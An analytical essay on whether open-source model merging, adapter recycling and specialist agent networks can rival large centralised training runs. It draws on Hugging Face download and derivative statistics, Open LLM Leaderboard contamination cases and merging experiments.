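The argument for this view starts with specialisation. Current models can solve PhD-level problems and then fail at trivial ones. Agents also differ in their tools and scaffolds, and a scaffold designed for one field often makes an agent worse in others. Different agents therefore end up good at different things. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) goes further and calls it fundamentally intractable to build one model that performs optimally on every task, comparing the attempt to asking a general practitioner to do brain surgery. But a general model doesn't need to be the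 best at everything for people to use it.

Specialised models remain in use because companies often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if the best models become cheap, specialised ones may still be slightly cheaper.

Specialist agents are only useful together if they can find each other and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think common protocols may matter as much as any single agent's skill. Their examples are the Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. With such protocols, an agent that can't do part of a task can pass it to one that can.

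At some point, a group of agents can do more than any member can alone. In the paper's example, one agent takes on a financial report. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to run code that analyses the trends, then writes the summary. The paper would call a network a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved tasks that none of its members could solve alone, over a broad enough range to count as general. The network might reach that point gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for dividing up work. Because people might not notice at the time, the paper recommends safeguards for whole markets of agents as well as for individual models.

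The example is weaker than the argument, because one agent with a search tool, a document reader and a way to run code could write the whole report. The four agents differ more in what they have access to than in what they can do. The premise about unevenness is also getting weaker. The paper cites a finding that most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours, but leading models now often finish tasks that take a person a day or more. The paper also allows that the agents may be copies of a single base model. A patchwork of copies would still be hard to oversee, but most of its ability would have come from one training run.

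### Are small specialists enough?

The cost argument is strongest if small models can do most of the work that agents do. Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) describes a system in which a large model interprets the request, tracks the context and divides up the job, and small models carry out the well-defined pieces. Most steps are narrower than the whole task, so they should need less general knowledge. Drexler estimates that small models process 10 to 100 times as much text per dollar as large ones. He mentions a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters, and notes that the best speech recognition models have at most about two billion. These examples don't show how much of agents' work small models could do.

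He also argues that specialists make better use of training compute. Developers get the best results by increasing parameters and training tokens together, so a model with ten times the parameters takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. The compute for one 500-billion-parameter model could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion parameters, or 10,000 models of five billion. The 10,000 small models would have 50 trillion parameters in total, a hundred times as many as the large one.

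But the same arithmetic means that the small models would need a hundred times as much training text in total, because there are 10,000 of them and each gets a hundredth of the tokens. Kimi K2 was already trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and nobody has a hundred times that much distinct, useful text. The specialists would have to train on much of the same material, and each would learn grammar and basic facts separately, so together they would hold far less than a hundred times as much knowledge. Fine-tuning them all from one base model avoids most of this waste, but somebody still has to pay for the base model. The argument for small specialists is therefore a good one about the cost of running AI, but a much less convincing reason to think that large training runs will stop mattering.

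### Coordination costs

The main objection to the claim about systems is that each added part creates more work and more chances for error. Four agents that all communicate with each other have 6 connections, and 40 have 780. Agents can also misunderstand an instruction or leave out something the next agent needed to know.

Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A general model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the whole task 74% of the time. Ten specialists, each right 99% of the time on its own step, would complete it 90% of the time if the handovers between them never failed. If each of the nine handovers succeeds 98% of the time, the specialists' rate falls to 75%, barely better than the general model's. At 97% it falls to 69%, so small losses at the handovers can cancel the specialists' advantage.

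Drexler accepts that coordination has been a problem. He blames the limited results so far on the human effort needed to build specialist models and connect them, since people who know cardiology or materials science rarely know how to train models. He argues that AI is taking over both jobs. AI assistants can help a cardiologist prepare data and train a model, and a large model can choose the specialist models and coordinate their work. Better coordination then makes further specialisation worthwhile.

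Tomašev and colleagues add that software agents have advantages over human organisations. They can exchange information very quickly, and one agent can coordinate all the others directly, which cuts the connections among 40 agents from 780 to 39. Errors don't have to multiply as in the example above, because one agent can check another's work and send it back.

These replies show that coordination can become cheap, but not that specialists will benefit most from it. A model good enough to divide a hard task, judge the results and correct the mistakes is usually good enough to do much of the task itself. Checking also costs money, which reduces the savings from using small models. The case for many agents is strongest where the parts have something a better general model would still lack, such as private data, special equipment or legal permission to act. Tomašev and colleagues make their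 forecast conditional, saying that if agents remain expensive to deploy and connect, the network will stay sparse and the patchwork will be delayed.

### What each claim predicts

Raffel's article and *Distributional AGI Safety* give neither dates nor probabilities. *AI's Linux Moment*, published in January 2023 by Hazy Research, a Stanford group, suggested that an age of open-source models might be starting, a view it called a "wildly optimistic take". It pointed to the smaller independent groups behind many of the important models and datasets. Open-weight models have since become widely used, but the leading ones now come from well-funded companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot. In June 2025 Drexler described the move from monolithic to orchestrated systems as a matter of months rather than years. Eighteen months later, agents often work in teams, usually with a large general model coordinating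 them. This fits his account of the coordinator better than his expectation of many independent specialists.

If the claim about parameters is right, then by the end of 2028 at least one widely used model should contain modules that several independent organisations trained on data they did not share. That model should perform nearly as well as one that a single developer trained with the same total compute. Modules should also keep working when the base model changes, as Raffel hoped. FlexOlmo's modules work only with the public model they were trained with. If contributors have to start again whenever a better base model appears, their work can't accumulate as it does in Linux.

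The claim about systems predicts that a mixed team of specialised agents will beat the best single model when both have the same tools, data and budget. The team has to win across many kinds of work, since a win in one field could come from one unusually good specialist. The claim also predicts that small models will do a growing share of agents' work, even as large ones get cheaper. The patchwork hypothesis makes the stricter prediction that a network will reach general ability before any of its members does. If one model with ordinary tools gets there first, the hypothesis is false, even if millions of specialised agents are at work by then.

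## What model hub statistics show about modification and use

Model hub statistics are mainly evidence about the claim that people will build capable models out of shared parameters, because those who fine-tune, adapt or merge open-weight models often publish the results. They offer much less evidence about the claim about systems of agents and tools, since a company that connects a model to its own databases has nothing to upload. Some statistics count published models and others count downloads, and the two give very different impressions of how much modification matters.

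### Published models

Hugging Face had 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million at the end of July, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on Hugging Face's summer report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That is an increase of about 2,500 models a day. By the end of November the total had passed three million, according to 凤凰网, which also reports about two million new repositories in the first ten months of the year. A repository is a folder of files that can hold a model, a dataset or a small hosted application, so the two million is not a count of new models.

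Each model repository counts once, whatever it contains, so someone who uploads five quantized versions of a model to separate repositories adds five to the total. The open-source view would predict growth in the number of models, but easy copying would also produce it.

Counts of derivatives are more informative, because they cover only models made from another model. Alibaba's Qwen family has the most. In March 2026, the spring edition of Hugging Face's *State of Open Source* report put the number at more than 113,000 (Ghosh, Kaffee and colleagues, 2026). Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes a figure of 151,448 from the summer edition, and 凤凰网 quotes one of over 170,000 from the autumn edition. Alibaba itself claimed over 300,000 in a statement that Fortune (2026) reported in August.

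| Published | Source | Derivatives of Qwen | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Ghosh and colleagues | Over 113,000 | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
| March 2026 | Ghosh and colleagues | Over 200,000 | Every model on Hugging Face with a Qwen tag |
| August 2026 | Constellation Research | 151,448 | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | Fortune | Over 300,000 | Alibaba's own count |
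| December 2026 | 凤凰网 | Over 170,000 | Derivatives on Hugging Face |

Hugging Face's three counts of derivatives are the best guide to growth, though they may not be exactly comparable. Constellation Research quotes a rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, growing from 113,000 to 151,448 derivatives would take 183 to 214 days, but the reports containing those two counts came out only 150 days apart. Either the spring count was some weeks old when Hugging Face published it, or the two counts were made in slightly different ways. Alibaba's larger figure may include models on other sites or models that only carry a Qwen tag.

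Qwen derivatives made up roughly 7% to 8% of the 2,500 models that the hub gained each day. Google's models had the second most derivatives, at 82,506. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models combined, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Qwen also leads in Lambert and Brand's stricter count, which leaves out re-uploads and unused models, so its lead doesn't depend on abandoned uploads.

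### How much of this is repackaging

Many derivatives are the same model in another file format. GGUF is a format for running models on ordinary computers, usually with quantized parameters. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the summer report, counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF. Qwen's own developers made 54 of them, or about one in 530.

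If all of these conversions are among the 151,448 derivatives, this one format accounts for 19% of them. The share of repackaged models must be higher, because people also convert models to other formats. For example, an account named mlx-community publishes models in MLX, a format for Apple computers.

Repackagers also complicate counts of whose models developers build on. According to Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune versions of models. Many of these are Qwen models. A developer who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may name that copy as the parent. If a count includes only immediate parents, the new model then adds to Unsloth's total instead of Qwen's.

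Chip companies do similar work. Nvidia and AMD each published over 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other companies, and optimised many of these models for their own chips. AMD uploaded many conversions of very large models but no original base model of that size. In this case, the large number of derivatives reflects work to make models run on different machines, not the addition of new abilities.

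### What people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of use. Hugging Face publicly shows only the last 30 days of downloads for each model, but the researchers, several of whom work there, used its internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per model per day, so that a program repeatedly fetching the same file would not inflate the count. They also excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the site had 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of all downloads.

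Hugging Face's records often don't state how a model was made. The researchers therefore took the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which came to 2,875 different models because many appeared in more than one week. Trained annotators read each model's documentation and recorded its parent model, its type and the methods used to make it. The table gives the percentage of downloads that went to models made with each method. The 2025 figures run to August.

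| Method | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Adapters and similar methods | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | 2.5% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning from feedback | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Merging | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

A model can appear in more than one row, and many models used none of these methods, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

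Quantization's share of downloads grew most, from about one in 90 to one in eight. Adapters gained more slowly. Merging's share fell by almost two thirds, to about one download in 77 by 2025, with nearly all of the drop between 2023 and 2024. Of the methods in the table, merging is closest to what the open-source view describes, since it combines several people's work in one set of parameters. Its decline is evidence against the view that people increasingly get their models by combining other people's, at least for popular public models.

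The decline in merging may look steeper than it was. For a model made from another, the annotators recorded only the methods used in the last step. If someone merges two models and somebody else publishes a quantized copy, downloads of the copy count under quantization. As more people came to use quantized copies, some downloads of merged models would have dropped out of the merging row. The figures are also shares of a growing total, so a smaller share need not mean fewer downloads. The sample contains only the most popular models, so it would miss thousands of merges with a few hundred users each.

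Language models that generate text, like those behind chatbots, are also a minority of the sample, with 20.3% of downloads in 2025. Image generators received 23.0%, and 22.9% went to models that sort text into categories or turn it into lists of numbers for search engines to compare. The table doesn't separate these types, so we can't tell from it how many of the adapters were for language models.

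Many of the adapters were for image generators. After Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, thousands of people trained adapters for it, and communities formed around libraries of artistic styles. A style adapter can make an image generator draw in watercolour, and a user can combine several. These users are assembling modules made by strangers, but combining styles is very different from a hospital and a newspaper each adding knowledge to a shared language model. A rising share of downloads for adapters is therefore much stronger evidence for the open-source view in image generation than in general reasoning.

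### Who supplies the downloaded files

In the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads of models released that year, at 16.4%. This account repackages models for a program that runs them on personal computers. Its share was larger than those of the two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%), combined. Together with mlx-community and comfy, which also repackage models, it accounted for over 22% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues compare such groups to cloud providers because the groups turn new models into something people can run.

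Whether this counts as decentralisation depends on which organisation is credited with each download. When a user downloads lmstudio-community's copy of a Qwen model, nearly all the model's ability comes from Qwen's developer. For some of their analyses, the researchers traced each model back through its parent models and credited its downloads to the developer of the original. If a model had several parents, as a merge does, they followed only the first one listed.

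On this basis, Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022, and their share then fell sharply. The share of developers outside the twenty largest rose from about 20% to over 50%. This is the strongest hub evidence against the view that a few developers supply nearly everything, because the shift remains after the researchers tried to credit original developers. But where they could find no parent model, they credited the uploader, which overstates the importance of small developers. They also gave a download of a small classifier or image model, which a small group can train from scratch, the same weight as a download of a large language model. Concentration began rising again in 2025, mainly because of DeepSeek and Qwen.

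### Family trees

A merged model has several parents, while most other derivatives have one. If contributors were steadily building on each other's work, hub records should contain long chains of modification and many models with more than one parent.

Longpre and colleagues found that about 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps from their base. If one person fine-tunes a Qwen model and another quantizes the result, the quantized version is two steps away. So even this 7% includes models whose capabilities only one person changed.

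Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked at published models rather than downloads. They collected the descriptions of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and linked each model to the parent its uploader named. The links form family trees, some very large, but the trees omit undeclared parents. An earlier map by Horwitz and colleagues covered about 1.1 million models.

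One tree, which starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants, 13 of them quantized copies and five fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own, so the other 128 models in the tree all come from those two. The model with the most direct descendants on the site was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

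Laufer and colleagues also measured how similar related models are by comparing their descriptions, which list details such as licence, language and task. They gave rare terms more weight than common ones. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its fine-tune. In biology, random mutation would tend to make siblings differ from each other at least as much as each differs from its parent. Here, people working separately on the same model made similar changes to its description.

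Some of these changes were consistent across the site. Support for many languages tended to narrow to English, documentation got shorter, and licences became more permissive, sometimes in breach of the original terms. This pattern doesn't fit well with a division of labour in which each contributor supplies something the others lack. The evidence is only indirect, though, because two medical models could have identical descriptions and still answer very different questions correctly.

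The ten largest families all grew slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Choksi and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Such brief interest is a serious problem for the open-source view as long as modules work only with the base model they were made for.

### How concentrated downloads are

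In the study by Longpre and colleagues, annotators examined 2,875 models that together received 49.6% of all downloads. These models are about 0.15% of the 1.88 million on the site. In a blog post, Ghosh and three colleagues, all of whom had also worked on the study, attributed the same share of downloads to the 200 most-downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total. Their figures are widely repeated but overstate the concentration by a factor of 14. The 2,875 models came from 265 weekly lists of 200 models each, which Ghosh and colleagues evidently treated as a single list of 200.

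Downloads are still very concentrated. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models as of 9 July 2026. The top 100 had 53.4% of that group's downloads, and the top ten had 24.8%. These percentages leave out the rest of the site, so they can't be compared directly with the 49.6%.

The other discrepancy is in the share of models that hardly anybody uses. Ghosh and colleagues report that about half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. A few months later, the summer report put the share at 85.6%, according to 华尔街见闻. New models that nobody had yet downloaded cannot explain the increase, because too few models were added in that time.

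In August 2025, 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads, and about 1.03 million, or 55%, had fewer. By the end of July 2026 the site had 1.08 million more models. Even if all of these had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to 71%. The summer figure implies that about 426,000 models had reached 200 downloads, half as many as a year earlier. A model's lifetime download total can't fall, so unless some 425,000 models with at least 200 downloads were removed from the site, the two reports must have counted downloads or models differently. The two figures therefore don't establish a trend.

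Both sources show that downloads are highly concentrated, which is what matters for comparing the views. Longpre and colleagues found that models with fewer than 200 downloads together accounted for 2.4% of all downloads. In the summer report, about 44,000 repositories, or 1.5% of the total, accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The vast majority of published modifications have almost no users outside the group that made them. They could still be valuable to that group, since a model for one company's invoices may need only one user.

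The number of likes users give a model is also a poor guide to how much it is used. The most-liked and most-downloaded models barely overlap, according to theCUBE Research, another analyst firm. Qwen3.8-27B collected over 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest rise of any model on the site, but The AI Wire reports that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded when the summer report came out.

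### What downloads cannot show

Old models stay at the top of download rankings partly because software keeps downloading them. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests download a small model from Meta called OPT-125M that few people use for anything else. To reduce this effect, many of their analyses count only the downloads from a model's first year.

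Download totals depend heavily on the counting rule. The leading model in Friedman's sample had 255.4 million downloads, 9.1% of the sample's total, so the 3,000 models together had about 2.8 billion. Fortune reports over three billion downloads of Alibaba's models alone in six months. Both figures exceed the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted for the whole site over five years. Use has grown, but much of the gap probably comes from counting repeated downloads. Totals from different sources are comparable only if they use the same rule.

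Even a careful count of downloads measures how often people fetch files, not how much they use them. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* states that downloads do not directly measure deployment, requests to a model or revenue. Suppose a company downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers, while a programmer's automated test downloads another model every day for a year. The company would add one download under the researchers' rule, and the programmer would add 365. The records also leave out models that their owners have since deleted or made private.

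Downloads are an even weaker measure of capability. The most downloaded model in Friedman's sample, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search. It can't write sentences or programs. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters had 83% of all downloads up to the summer of 2026, and those with more than 100 billion had 1%. This is partly because there are so many small models. Ghosh and colleagues cite a comparison from the ATOM Project that allows for this by looking only at the ten most popular models in each size range. There, a typical model with one to nine billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as one with over 100 billion.

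The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users had moved to very large models, which pulled up the mean, so it overstates how much the typical download grew. Neither figure measures whether an adapter or a merge made its base model better at a task, which can only be learned by testing the models.

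A lot of modification also happens in private. A bank that trains an adapter on its customers' records has good reasons not to publish it. Thinking Machines sells access to Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, and its customers don't have to upload what they make. Some public activity happens on other platforms. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* notes that Alibaba also releases models on its own, ModelScope. Hub counts could therefore miss a large share of the adapters in commercial use, and nobody outside the companies knows how large.

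The hub also doesn't record requests made to open or closed models through paid interfaces. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models account for 80% of AI use and 95% of revenue. If that is roughly right, even perfect download data would show only how people modify the models behind about a fifth of AI use.

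## Whether merging models and stacking adapters adds capability

Hugging Face launched its public Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 and for nearly two years used it to test merges and other open-weight language models on one fixed set of questions. Anyone could submit a model, and hobbyists competed for the top places. Fourrier, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let’s make it steep again*, report that the leaderboard had more than two million visitors in ten months.

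### Merges at the top of the leaderboard

The first version of the leaderboard averaged scores on six public tests, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions). Around the start of 2024, merges of small models reached the top. One of them ranked sixth overall and first among seven-billion-parameter models on 12 December 2023, according to a copy of its page (tomasmcm, 2023, *v1olet-marcoroni-go-bruins-merge-7b*). Its makers had blended two existing models with SLERP, which interpolates between two sets of parameters along an arc instead of a straight line. If the scores accurately measured capability, people with almost no computing budget were overtaking companies' much larger models.

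Users who tried the merges had doubts. One tester wrote that a fine-tuned Mistral model scoring 66.7 performed about as well as merges scoring around 76. The tester also found two larger models, both scoring below 76, clearly better than any merge of seven-billion-parameter models. These were one person's impressions, but the leaderboard's organisers had noticed something similar and had already hidden merges from the default view. gate369, whose merges had repeatedly come first, complained about this in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*. The organisers replied that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, test results often didn't carry over to actual use. They also said it was "almost impossible to get a clear view of the model lineage".

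### One suspect lineage

Lineage mattered because of contamination, meaning that a model's training data included test questions. A contaminated model can score well by reproducing memorized answers, and a model merged from it can inherit those answers.

A Hugging Face user, rishiraj, in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, described how this may have happened with a model called Marcoroni-7B-v3. Others in the discussion traced its descendants:

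| Step | Model | How its makers produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | una-cybertron-7b-v2 | Fine-tuning |
| 2 | MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | A merge that included step 1 |
| 3 | Marcoroni-7B-v3 | Further training of step 2 |
| 4 | Marcoro14-7B-slerp | A merge of step 3 with another model, itself a merge |
| 5 | distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Further training of step 4 |
| 6 | Beagle14-7B | A merge that included step 5 |

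The evidence against Marcoroni was circumstantial. Hugging Face had flagged a later version of the model in step 1 for contamination, and the two versions shared a dataset. debackerl pointed out in *Why use Marcoroni?* that Marcoroni's makers had added about 32,000 prompts of their own but never published them. More generally, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* reported that two popular training sets contained TruthfulQA prompts, which affected many high-scoring small models and the merges made from them.

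Marcoroni's makers then deleted it. Hugging Face seldom flags deleted models, because they no longer appear in the ranking, so Marcoroni went unflagged and its descendants stayed on the leaderboard. Maxime Labonne had made the merges in steps 4 and 6 and written widely used tutorials on merging. He said all these models should be flagged, including his own, and started again from parent models he thought were clean. He also thought the merges seemed to perform better than uncontaminated models. The developer of the model in step 1 went further, saying the improvement was real and that consistent flagging would remove the whole top fifty.

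Nobody in the discussion could settle this, because nobody knew what data the ancestor models had been trained on. Hugging Face had no good way to make uploaders declare their parent models or training sets. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, ajibawa-2023 asked for a separate ranking, but the staff preferred to add a "merge" tag, which relied on uploaders' honesty.

### How a score can rise without the model improving

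Contamination can build up through merging. If one parent model was trained on TruthfulQA questions and another on GSM8K questions, the merged model may keep some of the advantage on both benchmarks. Several forum users suspected this but didn't measure it.

Scores can also rise by luck, even when no test question has leaked. Suppose 100 merges each have a true accuracy of 70%. On a test with 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a score by about 1.4 points either way. If the merges' luck is independent, the best of the 100 will score about 73.6%. Related models tend to get the same questions right, so the real effect is smaller, but it accumulates over rounds of merging. Each round starts from the previous top scorer, whose parameters happen to suit those 1,000 questions, and the new merges inherit part of that fit. After several rounds, the test score has climbed, while accuracy on new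 questions may still be 70%.

People were selecting parents this way. *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* describes a program by Labonne that picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them. Fourrier and colleagues observed that choosing parents for their results on a test seemed to raise the merged model's results on that test without improving its quality in use, but said this needed more research. Large companies can benefit from the same effect, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out about Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, where a vendor could try dozens of private versions and publish only the one that scored best.

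Removing one leaked test from the average doesn't solve the problem. The maker of the Turdus model deliberately trained it on altered questions from Winogrande, another of the six tests. According to a model card that AlphaNeural reposted, Turdus's score on ARC, a science test, rose from 71.4% to 73.4%, and its average on the five tests other than Winogrande rose by 0.2 points. Base models may be contaminated too. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K and found signs of overfitting to the original in several model families, including Mistral's, which supplied the base for most of the small merges.

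### New tests and the end of the leaderboard

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests with harder ones. By then it had evaluated over 7,500 models, and some near the top had gone through more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning or merging. The first top ten on the new tests came mostly from well-funded companies, with Alibaba's Qwen2-72B in first place. This ranking is weak evidence against merging, because Hugging Face had started with hand-picked models and had not yet tested most community submissions.

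Merges did return to the upper ranks. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit complained that some models in the top 50 were merges that uploaders had entered as ordinary models, and gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen derivative as an example. fblgit didn't think that model was contaminated, so merging may have been producing models that scored respectably on the new tests too. It is hard to say how much the merging itself contributed. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, used 2,934 models from the second leaderboard to predict scores, and found that information about a model's parents and other relatives made the predictions considerably more accurate, as one would expect if derivatives inherit most of their ability.

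Small differences in rank meant little. In February 2025, Hugging Face found that its software had rejected some correct answers on the mathematics test because of their formatting. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the correction raised the average score on that test by 4.66 points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced the retirement of the leaderboard, which had evaluated over 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*.

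### Merging public models at random

A fairer test fixes the parent models in advance and doesn't select the winners. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four base models with three to eight billion parameters and downloaded 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. The versions had little in common; those of the smallest Llama model included one for controlling a smart home, one for judging offers on the television programme *Shark Tank*, and one altered to stop it refusing requests.

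For each base model, the researchers merged 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 fine-tuned versions, drawing 15 random combinations at each size, and also merged all 12. They gave every merge the same 16 tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the average difference from the base model, in percentage points, across the four base models. Unmerged, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 1.11 points below their base models, and only a quarter of them beat their base.

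| Method | 2 versions | 6 versions | 12 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with subspace boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES-Merging with subspace boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| TIES-Merging | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, was the most reliable. It beat the base model in about half of the merges of two versions, in 88% of the merges of four, and in every merge of six or more. TIES-Merging, which discards small and conflicting changes, and Model Stock, which stays near the base model when the versions diverge, made little difference. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which identify the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the parameters and rebalance them, did more harm as the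 number of versions grew. Subspace boosting, which strengthens the weaker directions, helped task arithmetic only in the largest merges.

So merging versions that are mostly worse than the base model can produce a model that is better than the base. The effect is real, and no one had selected the versions for their scores, but it is small. Going from the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the eight-billion-parameter one adds 3.5 points on the same tests, more than three times what merging 12 versions adds.

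Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best single version for three of the four base models. Their own figures cast doubt on this:

| Base model | Base score | Gain over base from merging all 12 | Score of the "best" version | Versions that beat the "best" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.3 | +0.89 | 50.4 | 2 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | +1.56 | 59.0 | 2 of 12 |
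| Qwen3 4B | 55.3 | +0.88 | 54.5 | 9 of 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.8 | +0.74 | 58.1 | 8 of 12 |

No version can beat the best one, so the paper must have used the wrong model for comparison or calculated its score differently. It reports a lead of 1.72 points for the smaller Qwen model. But three of that model's 12 versions beat the base model's 55.3, so the merge led the best version by less than 0.88 points, if at all. By the same reasoning, the lead was below 0.82 points for the smaller Llama model and below 0.74 for the larger Qwen. For the larger Llama model, the merge lost even to the version that scored 59.0. The comparison with the base models is still valid, but the claim that merges surpass their best parent remains unproven.

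### Recycling public adapters

A user with a particular task might care less about general tests than about finding useful adapters among the thousands that strangers have published. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) tested this with 958 public LoRA adapters for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Researchers in earlier studies had trained their own adapters. One of Liu and Je's colleagues, Colin Raffel, had proposed building models like open-source software, so he had reason to hope that recycling would work.

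The researchers chose 62 tasks, including solving mathematics problems, sorting tweets by topic and drawing inferences in German, and used 100 examples of each. Some merging methods give every adapter the same weight. Adaptive methods use the examples to choose the weights, often separately for each part of each layer. Anyone with 100 examples can also train a new adapter on them, so the researchers did this too and tested the merges with and without it.

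| Method (number of public adapters) | Accuracy without the new adapter | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (all 958) | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Equal weights (30) | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| Arrow (30) | 47.1% | 61.3% |
| LoraHub (30) | 56.3% | 66.3% |
| AdaMerging (30) | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| π-Tuning (20) | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| The researchers' own method (30) | 65.2% | 67.5% |

The base model alone scored 46.7%, and the new adapter alone scored 65.7%. Adaptive merging of public adapters can therefore improve the base model a lot, but hardly more than training one small adapter does. Arrow, which had improved performance on unfamiliar tasks when its developers trained the whole library themselves, added less than half a point with public adapters.

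The best result, 67.5%, is still 1.8 points above the new adapter alone. To see where those points came from, Liu and colleagues replaced the 30 public adapters with random numbers, kept the new adapter intact, and ran the procedure again. Accuracy was 67.2%, so 1.5 of the 1.8 points did not depend on what the contributors had taught their adapters. The researchers suspect that the extra adapters act as regularisation, which stops the model from fitting the quirks of its 100 examples too closely. Standard regularisation techniques gave at most 65.9%, so this explanation is incomplete.

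When the researchers rescaled each public adapter separately for each task, several beat the base model by more than 5% on some tasks. But few did meaningfully better than the new adapter, and some tasks had no helpful public adapter. Uploaders rarely describe their training data well enough for a user to know which adapter will help.

These results don't clearly support either view. A single adapter raised accuracy by 19 points, a large gain from downstream work, even if part of it came from learning the expected form of the answers. But the open-source view depends on contributions accumulating, so that the thousandth adapter benefits from the 999 before it. In this experiment, a user could have ignored nearly everyone else's work with almost no loss.

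### Why modules interfere

Part of the problem is that equal weighting dilutes each adapter. In a merge of 30, each contributes only a thirtieth of its change to the merged model, so even a perfect adapter for the task has little influence. This explains why including the new adapter improved the merge of 30 by four points but the merge of all 958 by only 0.1.

Giving every adapter its full weight causes a different problem. An adapter's changes to the tenth layer work with signals from the first nine. During training, those signals came from the base model and the adapter's own changes to those layers. Stacking a second adapter on top alters the signals, so the first adapter's changes to later layers receive inputs that did not occur in its training. Two adapters can each work well alone and fail together, even if they change different parameters. Large changes make this worse. In the study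 by Hitit and colleagues, TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the parameters several times as far from the base as the other methods did, and they also lost the most accuracy.

Interference is weaker when the parts have clearly separate roles. Hitit and colleagues merged mathematics models with medical ones, and the merged model did almost as well on each subject as a merge of models from that subject alone. Merging across subjects is useful to anyone who wants one model instead of two, but it preserves existing abilities more than it creates new ones.

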